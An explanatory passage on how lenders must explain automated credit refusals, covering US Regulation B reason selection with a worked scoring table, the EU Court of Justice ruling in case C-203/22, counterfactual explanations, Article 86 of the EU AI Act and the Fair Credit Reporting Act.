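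The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a simple scoring system gives these points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
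| Income | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Payment record | 50 | 45 | 45 |

The applicant lost the most points on credit history when compared with people who just passed, and on income when compared with all applicants. The loss was 25 points in each case. Both reasons are accurate and both methods are lawful. The main reason depends on the comparison, just as an integrated gradients explanation depends on the baseline. This system is simple enough to print in full, but knowing exactly how it works doesn't determine which reason the letter should put first.

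European law requires something closer to an account of the process. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

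The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that standard, giving someone a neural network's weights would not be an adequate explanation. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

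A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out what matters most. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan partly because of her postcode, but would have approved it if she had earned £5,000 more. Telling her only about the income would be accurate, but it would omit a reason she might have challenged in court. To detect the postcode's effect, someone must be able to vary it too. This requires access to the model and the list of its inputs, but not an understanding of every neuron.

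Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People can demand it from the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The right covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so lawyers may dispute its start date, but people can hardly rely on it before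 the rules on high-risk systems apply.

Amodei cites mortgages as a use where opacity is a legal barrier, because lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. It is a barrier for a lender that can't establish the main reasons for its model's decisions, and a lender that takes those reasons from SHAP scores without further tests could give wrong ones. But a lender can check a suspected reason by changing that factor and running the model again, even if nobody understands the model's internals.

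Even with a full account of the model's internals, a loan applicant would not know whether the lender had the right facts. If a credit report contributed to a refusal, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and to have mistakes in it investigated. Someone whose report wrongly lists a missed payment needs to know that the payment record counted against them, and who can correct it.
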